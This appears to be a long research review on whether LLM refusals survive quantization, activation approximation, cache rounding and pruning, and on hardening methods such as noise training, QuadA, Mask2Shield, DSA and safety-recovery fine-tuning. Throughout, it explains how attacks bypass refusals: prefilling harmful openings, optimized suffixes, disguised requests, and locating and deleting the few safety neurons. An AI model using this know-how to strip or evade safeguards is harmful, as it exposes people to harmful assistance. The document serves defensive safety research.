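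Qwen2-7B-Instruct does little to settle the question, because 4-bit weights didn't weaken it. Its HarmBench rate was 29.7% as released and 27.7% under W4A16. Ordinary training lowered these rates to 11.0% and 8.7%, and refining the highest-scoring layers lowered them to 10.7% and 8.3%. Under W4A4 the model produced gibberish, with a perplexity above 3,000. The search for refusal phrases counted every attack as a success, because gibberish contains no refusals. Llama Guard counted 72% as successes, and HarmBench's classifier counted none, because gibberish contains no useful harmful advice.

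### Noise from the start of pretraining

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend previous work on the safety basin and add noise much earlier. In their tests, the basin widened with model size. It was nearly twice as wide in Qwen2.5-32B as in the 7-billion-weight version, and the 0.5-billion-weight version hardly had one. The safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic language ability in the Llama and Qwen models they studied, but much narrower in Mistral.

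By these estimates of basin width, Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 90% on plainly harmful requests under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If its weights have a typical size of 0.02, a 4-bit rounding error 9% as large as the weights corresponds to noise of about 0.0018, which is below that level, and a 3-bit error corresponds to about 0.0036, which is above it. The comparison is crude, but it fits the audits in which models' safety held at 4 bits and began to fail at fewer bits.

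Chen and colleagues also prove that if you average a model's safety score over noise of size ν, changing the weights by a total length *D* can lower that average by at most *D*/(√(2π) ν). For ν = 0.003, this guarantee no longer rules out any drop in the score once the length reaches about 0.0075. The 4-bit rounding error of such a model has a length of around 150, which is 20,000 times as much. Because the bound holds even for the worst possible direction of change, it is far too cautious to be useful for predicting the effect of compression that isn't designed to undermine safety.

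To widen the basin, they train with the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO. It adds fresh noise to the weights for each training example, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones. Unlike SAM, it needs only one forward and backward pass per update. They pretrained a GPT-2 with 127 million weights with GO, using noise of 0.01, and compared it with copies trained by AdamW and SAM. The table shows the loss on ordinary text after they added noise of various sizes to the finished models.

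| Training method | No noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| SAM (ρ = 1.0) | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

The three models performed about equally well at the noise level used to train GO. GO did better at two to three and a half times that level, so training at one noise level protected it against considerably higher ones. Its loss without noise was slightly higher.

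In a pair of longer runs, fine-tuning on a set of instructions with the usual optimizer raised the loss on the original web text from 2.94 to 3.49 after AdamW pretraining and from 2.97 to 3.37 after GO, so GO also reduced forgetting. These tests measured resistance to noise and forgetting in a small model without safety training, and they involved neither compression nor refusals. They are still relevant because they show that noise training can make the loss around a model much flatter with little downside. They don't show whether a few hours of noisy safety training could do the same for refusals in a finished 8-billion-weight model.

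### Errors in the activations

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an application provider rounds or simplifies a model's activations but leaves its weights at 16 bits. Each layer of a language model contains a block that widens its list of activations with one matrix and then narrows it with another. The researchers recorded the errors that several methods cause just before each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The errors roughly followed a Gaussian before the widening matrix and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, before the narrowing matrix.

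The methods they tried on the released model included SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, which round activations, and TEAL, which sets the smallest activations to zero. They measured perplexity on ordinary text and attack success on 520 harmful requests.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fitted noise before widening | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit activations | 0.027 | 9.56 | 41.9% |
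| SmoothQuant, 4-bit activations | 0.035 | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| OmniQuant, 8-bit activations | 0.029 | 9.85 | 33.5% |
| OmniQuant, 4-bit activations | 0.036 | 10.79 | 47.1% |
| TEAL, 10% set to zero | – | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| TEAL, 25% set to zero | – | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| TEAL, 50% set to zero | – | 8.57 | 57.1% |

The TEAL results are the most alarming, because removing a quarter of the activations barely changed perplexity but let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Replacing the model's internal functions with polynomials, which lets it run on encrypted data, also raised attack success, to between 21% and 58%.

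In the quantization rows, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the rounding step about 16 times larger, so the fitted noise should grow about as much, but it grew by a third or less. Some other source of error, perhaps the way the methods rescale or clip activations, seems to dominate at 8 bits. The safety losses at 8 bits are also far larger than in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, where models kept their safety with both weights and activations at 8 bits. So I hesitate to treat these figures as typical of 8-bit activation quantization.

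Next they injected artificial noise of the fitted shapes into ten aligned models and gradually increased it. Attack success first rose while the models still wrote sensible text, then fell as more noise made their answers meaningless. They call the noise level where attack success peaks the most vulnerable approximation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 before the widening matrix raised attack success from 0.19% to 69%. Perplexity also nearly doubled, from 8.05 to 14.79, though Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as negligible. In Llama-2-7B, by contrast, attack success rose from 1% to 57% with almost no change in perplexity. The noise added to Llama-3.1-8B was also more than twice as large as the noise they measured from real 4-bit activation quantization.

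Most of the damage came from noise in the early layers: layers 0 to 3 in the Llama and Phi models, and the first five to seven layers in the others. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the activations for harmful prompts are normally close together and separate from those for harmless prompts. The approximation scattered the activations for harmful prompts, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.52 to 0.40, and they overlapped with those for harmless prompts.

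### QuadA and its controls

QuadA, Zhang and colleagues' hardening method, adds three things to ordinary DPO:

- noise in the activations at the most vulnerable level, while the model computes the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies;
- a restriction of that noise to the sensitive early layers;
- a term that rewards the model for keeping the first-layer activations of different training prompts similar, so that harmful prompts stay clustered.

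The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\,\varepsilon}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\cos\big(f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_i),f_1^{\varepsilon}(x_j)\big)\big]$$

The superscript ε marks quantities that the model computes with noise, *f*₁ is the output of the first layer, and λ is 0.5. They trained each model for one pass over 73,900 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Adding noise only to the later layers gave little protection, and adding it to every layer raised perplexity without making the model any safer. After training, the harmful prompts again form a separate cluster in projections of the first layer, which is the purpose of the third component.

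Besides the control copies without noise, they trained others with noise 10% larger than the most vulnerable level. These are the attack success rates under approximation noise:

| Model | DPO without noise | DPO with noise 10% larger | QuadA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |

Extra safety training alone can't explain these gains. For Llama-3.1-8B, it left the attack success rate close to the released model's 69%, while adding noise to the training brought the rate almost to zero. This is the best-controlled evidence that noise training can make refusals sturdier than ordinary safety training does.

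The middle column doesn't fit that explanation well, though. If noise training flattened the loss around the model, training with slightly too much noise should work about as well as training with the right amount, as it did for GO. Here a 10% mismatch left nearly half the attacks successful. The most vulnerable noise level is close to the point where the model breaks down, so the larger noise may have made the training signal useless. The model may instead have learned to cope with only one noise level, but other results in the paper point against that, since the hardened models kept attack success low across a range of noise levels above and below the one used in training. The two findings are difficult to reconcile without knowing more about the runs.

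The more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues tested the hardened models under injected noise, the same kind as in training. They measured real activation quantization and sparsification only on the released models, before hardening, so there is no figure for how QuadA's Llama-3.1-8B does with SmoothQuant's 4-bit activations or with TEAL. Rerunning those settings would have been the obvious next step, and the starting figures of 55% and 57% leave plenty of room for an improvement to show.

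The noise also seems to help against disguised requests. With DRA, a jailbreak that hides a harmful question in a word puzzle, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 75.3% before training, 58.4% after DPO without noise and 0.2% after QuadA. With GCG, which appends an optimized suffix, the figures were 36.0%, 34.9% and 0.0%. With rates this low, the first thing to check is over-refusal, because a model that refuses nearly anything unusual would produce the same numbers, and perplexity on encyclopedia text wouldn't reveal it.

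### Rounding in the attention cache

Xu and colleagues studied another kind of activation error, the rounding of the key–value cache, and found damage with a very different structure. Using 520 harmful requests, they measured the share of each model's refusals that turned into compliance. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

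Bit width alone predicted little about how many refusals would flip. In Qwen-2.5-7B, simple simulated 8-bit rounding of the cache flipped 0.2% of refusals, while two 8-bit number formats available in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, flipped 7.1% and 30.3%.

They trace the failures to outlier channels. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that the cache stores for each token, and a few channels vary over a much wider range than the rest. If the whole layer shares one rounding step, those few channels determine its size. Suppose the widest channel spans 20 units and the channel that carries the refusal signal spans 0.4. With 4 bits, the shared step is 20/15, or about 1.3, so the refusal channel's whole range fits inside a single step and rounding erases the signal. If each channel had its own step, the refusal channel's step would be about 0.03.

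To test this, they compared the two schemes at the layer where rounding did the most damage. Giving each channel its own rounding step removed all the flipped refusals in Gemma-2-9B, 77% in Mistral-7B and 55% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They argue that in the models where this helped less, the refusal signal lies partly in the outlier channels.

The error from cache rounding is very unlike independent Gaussian noise because it wipes out some channels completely and hardly touches others. How closely noise training could imitate it depends on how the developer scales the noise. *Aligned but Fragile* tests models with activation noise proportional to the activations' normal variation. Training with noise scaled that way for each channel would add the least noise to the channels that vary least, which cache rounding damages most. QuadA adds noise of the same scale to every activation in a block, which is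 closer to a shared rounding step.

The location of the damage also differs from what QuadA assumes. Xu and colleagues rounded one layer's cache at a time and found that the most sensitive layer came early in some models but not in others. In Yi-1.5-9B it was layer 31 of 48, and rounding any one of 33 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals. The results also differ for models that both studies tested. In Phi-3.5-mini, Zhang and colleagues place the sensitive layers at 0 to 3, while cache rounding did the most harm at layer 12. In Mixtral-8x7B, they place them at 0 to 4, while cache rounding did the most harm at layer 11. Both studies can be right, because noise in the feed-forward blocks and rounding in the attention cache are different errors. But a developer who hardened only the first four layers of Phi-3.5-mini would leave the layer most sensitive to cache rounding unprotected.

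Compression can also make a model lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just making it more compliant. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the harmful requests it had refused before, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Wider refusal margins wouldn't restore that ability, and might increase refusals of harmless requests further.

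### From noise to rounding and pruning

Training with noise should also protect refusals against rounding if the two kinds of error damage refusals in similar ways. *Aligned but Fragile* reports the effects of both on Llama-3-8B as released. Weight noise at level 1 raised perplexity to 10.4, compared with 9.0 for 4-bit weights, but it raised attack success by only 3 to 4 points, depending on the judge, compared with about 10 for 4-bit weights. So rounding harmed ordinary text less than the noise did, but harmed refusals about three times as much. (The paper gives no unit for the noise levels, but they are probably thousandths, since a standard deviation of 1 would swamp the weights.)

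This result comes from one model, and the rounding could have been unusually harmful by chance. But it agrees with the study by Razan and Shivam, in which weight noise predicted too few flipped refusals. A developer who sets the noise level to match how much compression raises perplexity would therefore probably train with too little noise. Matching the change in refusals is safer.

How a method draws its noise also matters. GO draws new noise for every training example, so an error that would lower many refusal margins at once is only ever tested on one prompt. The refinement in *Aligned but Fragile* tests each random direction on a shared batch, which is closer to real rounding, but it averages over directions instead of giving extra weight to the worst ones.

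*Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to real deployment but does not test safety. Adding noise during training maintained or improved Qwen2.5-3B's full-precision scores on seven benchmarks. The researchers also ran a vision-language model on a small device at 15-bit precision. When this model was trained with noise, the cosine similarity between its quantized and unquantized activations stayed above 0.95 in every layer. Without noise, the activations drifted further. However, 15-bit quantization is very mild, and similar activations are weak evidence about refusals, as Kadadekar's damaged copies showed.

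The case that noise training also protects against pruning is weaker. GO resists noise well beyond its training level, which is mildly encouraging because pruning errors are larger than rounding errors. But this doesn't show whether it resists errors that all point towards zero, as pruning errors do. *Aligned but Fragile* uses SNIP and Wanda only to pick layers and never prunes a model. TEAL's sparsification is the closest method to pruning in this work, since it also deletes small values, but its results come from models without hardening.

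How much of the gain comes from extra safety training depends on the method. In *Aligned but Fragile*, extra safety training accounts for most of the improvement under real quantization, and refinement adds only about as much as the variation between near-identical models. In QuadA it accounts for little, but the remaining gain was measured against the same kind of noise that the model trained on. A developer would do well to start with ordinary safety training, which cut the failures of 4-bit Llama-3-8B by more than half, and to add noise only if tests on real compressed copies show a further gain.

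## Can refusal be spread across more weights so that pruning cannot remove it?

Training with noise prepares a model for small errors in every weight, but pruning deletes some weights completely. If refusal depends mostly on a few weights, pruning them could remove it, even if the model tolerates small errors in the rest. Several groups have therefore tried to make refusal depend on more of the model's weights.

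### How few weights a refusal can depend on

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched Llama-2's chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Many other weights served both purposes, and removing those also greatly reduced the model's general ability.

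Other estimates range widely, partly because some researchers count single weights and others count neurons. A neuron here is usually one activation in the widened middle of a layer's feed-forward block, together with the weights into and out of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, could restore 90% of a model's safety performance by intervening on about 5% of its neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* puts the share below 1% of all parameters, mostly in the attention layers. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that refusal can depend on one neuron, in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights.

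These figures describe how little an informed attacker has to change. Someone who compresses a model in good faith isn't looking for those weights, but ordinary pruning may still remove them. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on users' own devices, pruning scores small, specialized safety weights as unimportant because refusing is a tiny part of what the model was trained to do. The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues found partly fit this description, since they were not among the most important for ordinary instructions. Wanda and SparseGPT usually score weights using ordinary text.

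### Relearning refusal without the usual neurons

The methods for spreading refusal share a training idea:

1. Find the neurons that currently contribute most to refusal.
2. Make them unavailable while the model trains on harmful requests, so that it has to learn to refuse with its other neurons.
3. Make them available again before release.

Suppose a refusal has a margin of 6, and 5 of that comes from 100 neurons. Switching those neurons off during training leaves a margin of only 1, so the loss produces large updates to the rest of the model. If training raises the rest's contribution to 5, the finished model has a margin of 10 with all neurons active, and still has a margin of 5 if someone deletes the original 100. The method has both spread the margin and widened it, which could increase over-refusal. The new contribution could also still be concentrated in another small group of neurons.

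SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues introduced in early 2026, freezes the safety neurons during preference optimization, so their weights can't change but they still affect the model's output. In the example, the margin would stay at 6 throughout, so the loss would do little to train the other neurons.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead switches off the safety neurons during training. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one. On the harmful request, the model is trained to refuse while its safety neurons output zero for the first 50 tokens. On the harmless one, all the neurons work, and the model is trained to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of the original. Each update combines both losses. Training used only 600 pairs and four passes over them.

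In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) rank the safety neurons, switch off the most important fifth, and start training with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and harmful replies plus ordinary instructions. Every 200 steps they switch off another fifth, until none of the original safety neurons work. They argue that a model that loses all of these neurons at once forgets much of its safety training and some of its general ability, so it takes more data to repair. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the average harmfulness of the model's answers under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.23 with gradual removal and 0.38 when they removed all the neurons at the start.

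Distributed Safety Alignment, or DSA, also tries to stop refusal from settling in a new small group. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, switch off the 8,000 neurons whose removal should hurt refusal most. They also apply dropout to the remaining neurons, which means switching off a random 15% of their activations at each step and scaling up the others to compensate. If neuron *j* contributes *c_j* to the refusal margin and *p* is the dropout rate, the margin then varies from step to step with variance

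$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

A margin of 6 can come from two neurons contributing 3 each or from twelve contributing 0.5 each. The margin's variance is about 3.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Because the refusal loss curves upward, a margin that varies more has a higher average loss, so training favours the spread-out version. That version also survives an attack better, since removing the two largest contributors leaves a margin of 5, compared with 0 for the concentrated version.

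In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) deal with the same problem by periodically repeating the search for safety neurons during training. As refusal moves to new neurons, the method finds those and switches them off too. They criticize SafeNeuron for choosing its neurons only once, before the weights have changed. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also chose neurons once, and found further searches unnecessary against the attacks they tried.

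### Finding the safety neurons again

A fair test can't reuse the list of safety neurons from training, because the model has learned to refuse without them. Mask2Shield, DSA and Addition by Subtraction all test with attacks that search the hardened model afresh for safety neurons and remove the ones they find.

Ying et al. and Xie et al. both used the removal attack from the SafeNeuron work. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 313 harmful requests after the attack. "Ordinary safety training" is DPO without special treatment of neurons.

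| Model | Unhardened (Ying / Xie) | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 / 279 | 245 | 183 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 / 270 | 255 | 56 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 / 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 / 62 | 23 | 23 | 30 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 273 / 273 | 128 | 69 | 1 | 3 |

Switching neurons off generally protected refusals much better than freezing them, but on Gemma-7B, Mask2Shield did slightly worse than ordinary safety training. The two groups' results for the unhardened Gemma-7B also differ by a factor of more than three, although they ran what should be the same attack, so small differences between the methods mean little. Across the ten models that Ying and colleagues tested, the number of successful attacks ranged from 80 to 279 before hardening and from 1 to 44 after.

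Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They report average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, not attack success rates. In training, they had used the search method of the TwinBreak attack. TwinBreak removes neurons in rounds, and they score each request by its most harmful answer across five rounds. NeuroStrike, an attack they had not trained against, uses a different search method.

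| Model | TwinBreak, before → after hardening | After hardening, 15 rounds | NeuroStrike, before → after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.79 → 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.44 |

Tripling the number of rounds did only slightly more damage. Protection against NeuroStrike was uneven, though, and Qwen3-4B kept about half of its original vulnerability. The hardened models were also safer against disguised requests, which don't change the weights. Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate across ten kinds of disguise fell from 48% to 18%.

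Mask2Shield also reduced the success of TwinBreak, an attack with a different search method. After five rounds of TwinBreak, the attack success rate on the HarmBench requests was 94% for the original Gemma 2 9B and 1% for the hardened version. The hardened Llama-2 7B still gave harmful answers to 12% of the requests.

Xie and colleagues measured how far DSA spreads refusal by repeatedly finding and removing the most important refusal neurons of Qwen2.5-7B until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. The original model reached that point after losing 183 neurons, and the hardened one after losing 8,004, about 44 times as many. The 8,004 figure is almost exactly the number of neurons they had switched off in training. This could be coincidence, or it could mean that the redundancy extends to about as many neurons as were switched off. In a separate test, the hardened model still gave only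 39 harmful answers after three rounds of removal totalling 10,191 neurons.

Resistance to one way of choosing neurons doesn't guarantee resistance to another. When Xie and colleagues switched off 1,000 neurons in training instead of 8,000, the model gave no harmful answers under the main attack but 168 under a different scoring rule. They chose 8,000 after comparing results on several attacks, so the attacks they describe as unseen influenced the design. DSA also gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection against removal of the refusal direction, reducing harmful answers only from 299 to 289.

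### How much comes from switching neurons off

Each group ran a control with the same kind of safety training but without switching off the safety neurons. Each score is the number of harmful answers out of 313, except for Addition by Subtraction, which uses average harmfulness.

| Method and model | Unhardened | Control | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 2 |
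| Mask2Shield, Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 7 |
| Addition by Subtraction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| DSA, Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 21 to 38 | 9 |

(DSA's range covers plain refusal training and two variants that use only the fixed mask or only dropout.)

In Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction, most of the gain comes from choosing the right neurons to switch off. Switching off the same number of random neurons was barely better than switching off none, with 209 harmful answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B and a score of 0.50 for Gemma-2-2B.

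In the DSA experiments, by contrast, plain refusal training, or training with only one of the two disturbances, already removed almost all of the vulnerability, and the full method prevented only 12 to 29 more harmful answers. This may be because Xie and colleagues trained more heavily, using 2,000 harmful prompts and a learning rate 20 times that of Ying and colleagues. Heavy enough refusal training may spread refusal by itself, at least enough to resist this attack. A developer who has trained a model heavily to refuse should therefore expect less from these methods than the headline figures suggest.

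### Over-refusal and lost ability

Relearning refusal under such pressure can easily make a model refuse ordinary requests. When Ying and colleagues left out the loss that preserves ordinary answers, the attack hardly ever succeeded, but the model used refusal phrases in 27 to 73 of 100 replies to school mathematics problems, depending on the model. With that loss included, no replies contained refusal phrases. Mathematics problems are a weak test of over-refusal, though, because they look nothing like harmful requests.

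XSTest is a better check for over-refusal because it contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program. On these questions, DSA raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 4.0% to 4.8% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 3.2% to 3.6%, while SafeNeuron raised them to 7.6% and 5.2%. Over-refusal also depended on how many neurons DSA switched off during training. The version that switched off only 1,000 answered just 32.5% of a set of harmless requests.

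Addition by Subtraction changed over-refusal by at most four points and reduced it in two of the four models. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions and tested on the remaining 100. Because the training and test questions were so similar, the results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle other harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The effect on general ability depends on the model. Mask2Shield lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 33% to 26% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 74% to 79%. The largest drops from Addition by Subtraction were 3.7 points on a science test for Llama-3-8B and 3.2 on a general-knowledge test for Llama-3.2-3B. DSA appears to improve ability, taking Qwen2.5-7B from 74% to 81% on mathematics, probably because its training data included reasoning problems. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of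 spreading refusal.

### Ordinary pruning is a different test

The published experiments on Mask2Shield, DSA and Addition by Subtraction measure how well refusal resists deliberate removal. None of them tests a hardened model after ordinary compression, whether by magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT or quantization.

In the "WANDA" column of the DSA results, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers fall from 87 to 4. This result is for an attack that uses Wanda's scores, not for ordinary Wanda pruning. Xie and colleagues removed the 3,700 neurons that the Wanda score ranked as most important, whereas ordinary Wanda pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores.

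The amounts also differ. In Qwen2.5-7B, 3,700 neurons are about 0.7% of the feed-forward neurons, whereas a converter might delete half the weights in every large matrix, including the attention matrices, which DSA leaves untouched in training. If attention layers hold part of the refusal mechanism, as *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports, spreading refusal within the feed-forward blocks protects only part of it.

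The closest test to ordinary pruning is a control in the Mask2Shield experiments. Ying and colleagues randomly deleted up to 10% of the neurons in a hardened Llama-3.2-1B, and the model gave one or two harmful answers out of 313. Deleting the top-ranked 5% instead led to 18 harmful answers, and after deleting the top-ranked 10% the model wrote only nonsense. The random result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because they don't report how the unhardened model behaves under random deletion or whether the randomly pruned copies still wrote sensible text.

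### When redundant copies fail together

A simple calculation suggests why spreading refusal ought to help against ordinary pruning. Suppose a model has *k* independent mechanisms, any one of which is enough to make it refuse, and pruning destroys each with probability *p*. The model loses its refusal only if all of them fail, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{all fail}) = p^k$$

With *p* = 0.3, a single mechanism fails 30% of the time, and three copies of it all fail 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Harsher pruning requires more copies. At *p* = 0.5, three copies all fail 12.5% of the time, and it takes six to bring this below 2%.

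The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but pruning doesn't delete weights at random. It ranks them by a score, and copies of the same behaviour may get similar scores. Suppose that in a tenth of cases all three copies depend on low-scoring weights and disappear together. If each copy still fails 30% of the time overall, the chance of losing all three is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^3 \approx 0.11$$

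In the other 90% of cases, each copy fails with probability 0.222. The risk is now 11%, four times the estimate that assumes independent failures, and adding copies cannot bring it below 10%.

Wanda could remove every copy of refusal together, because its score for a weight depends partly on the weight's typical input on sample text. If the neurons that carry refusal are active mainly on harmful requests, and the sample contains none, every weight that takes input from those neurons gets a low score, including those in the copies that hardening added. Magnitude pruning ignores inputs, so it avoids this problem, but it could still remove all the copies if they depend on small weights.

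Scoring weights by their importance to refusal can also protect all the copies of a refusal behavior at once. When Wei and colleagues scored Llama-2's weights this way and deleted the lowest-scoring ones, the model became slightly safer under attack. Deleting only 10% of the weights at random made it noticeably less safe and pushed its accuracy below 50%. Whether redundant refusals survive pruning may therefore depend as much on how the weights are scored as on how many copies there are, and whoever prunes the model chooses the scoring, not the developer.

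### What spreading might do for rounding

Spreading refusal across more weights could also help it survive quantization, even though quantization deletes no neurons. If four times as many weights each matter a quarter as much to the refusal margin, the total margin stays the same, but independent rounding errors cancel better and typically shift it half as far. This would give about the same benefit as one extra bit of precision per weight.

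Refusal that has been spread across more weights may not survive rounding. Ying and colleagues made 2,400 updates with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so a typical weight could move by at most about 0.0024 and probably moved much less. The changes that created the backup refusals may therefore be smaller than typical 4-bit rounding errors, which are about 0.0018. The backups could still work, because training moves many weights in a coordinated way while rounding errors mostly cancel. Xie and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which should have produced larger changes, so DSA's backups would be more likely than Ying and colleagues' to survive 4-bit storage.

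## Do refusals trained to hold beyond the first few words survive compression better?

Spreading refusal across more weights gives a model more ways to begin a refusal. Another kind of hardening trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to answer. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens a model writes, so if compression changes one of them, the model may go on to answer the harmful request. A model that can still refuse at the tenth or fiftieth token could recover from such a change.

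### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 5.4% when the researchers started its replies with "I cannot fulfill". Pretraining already teaches a model to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach it to start one.

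Conversely, writing the start of a harmful answer for the model, known as prefilling, raised the attack success rate of the aligned models from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. Later models have the same weakness. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), prefilling succeeded 47.4% of the time against Llama-3.1 8B before any further fine-tuning.

To find where in a reply the aligned model differs from the unaligned one, Qi and colleagues gave both models the same harmful answer *h* and compared their predictions at each position *k*:

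$$D_k=\sum_z \pi_{\text{aligned}}(z\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z\mid x,h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x,h_{<k})}$$

Here *z* runs over every possible next token, and $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there were only two options, refusing and complying. If the aligned model refuses with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.30, the divergence is 1.14. If the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.30, it is about 0.001. In the Llama and Gemma models tested, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

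Ordinary safety training does little to make refusals hold beyond the first few words. Human-written example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. DPO has a similar gap because its loss depends on the log-probabilities summed over all the tokens in each reply. Training can widen the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer by 20 just by making the harmful answer's first token very unlikely, and the loss is the same as if that change had been spread across the whole answer.

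*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a gradient-based explanation for why refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Supervised training pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", the base model finds the rest of the refusal easy to predict, so most of the learning happens at the start. The proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but the measured values were nearer 0.5. That would only halve the push, so the effect probably explains only part of why the training is concentrated in the first few words.

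### Training on replies that start badly

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal:

1. Collect harmful requests, each with a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*. They used 256.
2. For each training example, pick a number *k*. Half the time *k* is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
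3. Put the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer after the request, and train the model to write the refusal from there.
4. Mix in ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, so that its other behaviour stays the same.

The loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

with α = 0.2, where *x′* and *y′* are the ordinary instructions and answers. The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening itself.

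They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat this way and attacked it again. These are the attack success rates on their 330 requests:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, worst reply counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The protection extends further into a response when training includes longer harmful openings. With training openings of up to 5 tokens, attacks that prefilled 5 tokens succeeded 3.0% of the time, but attacks that prefilled 40 succeeded 41.8% of the time. With training openings of up to 100 tokens, attacks succeeded only 6.7% of the time even when they prefilled 160 tokens.

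The training reduced the model's ordinary abilities only slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed. However, none of these benchmarks measures over-refusal. Requests hidden in code still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, called deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

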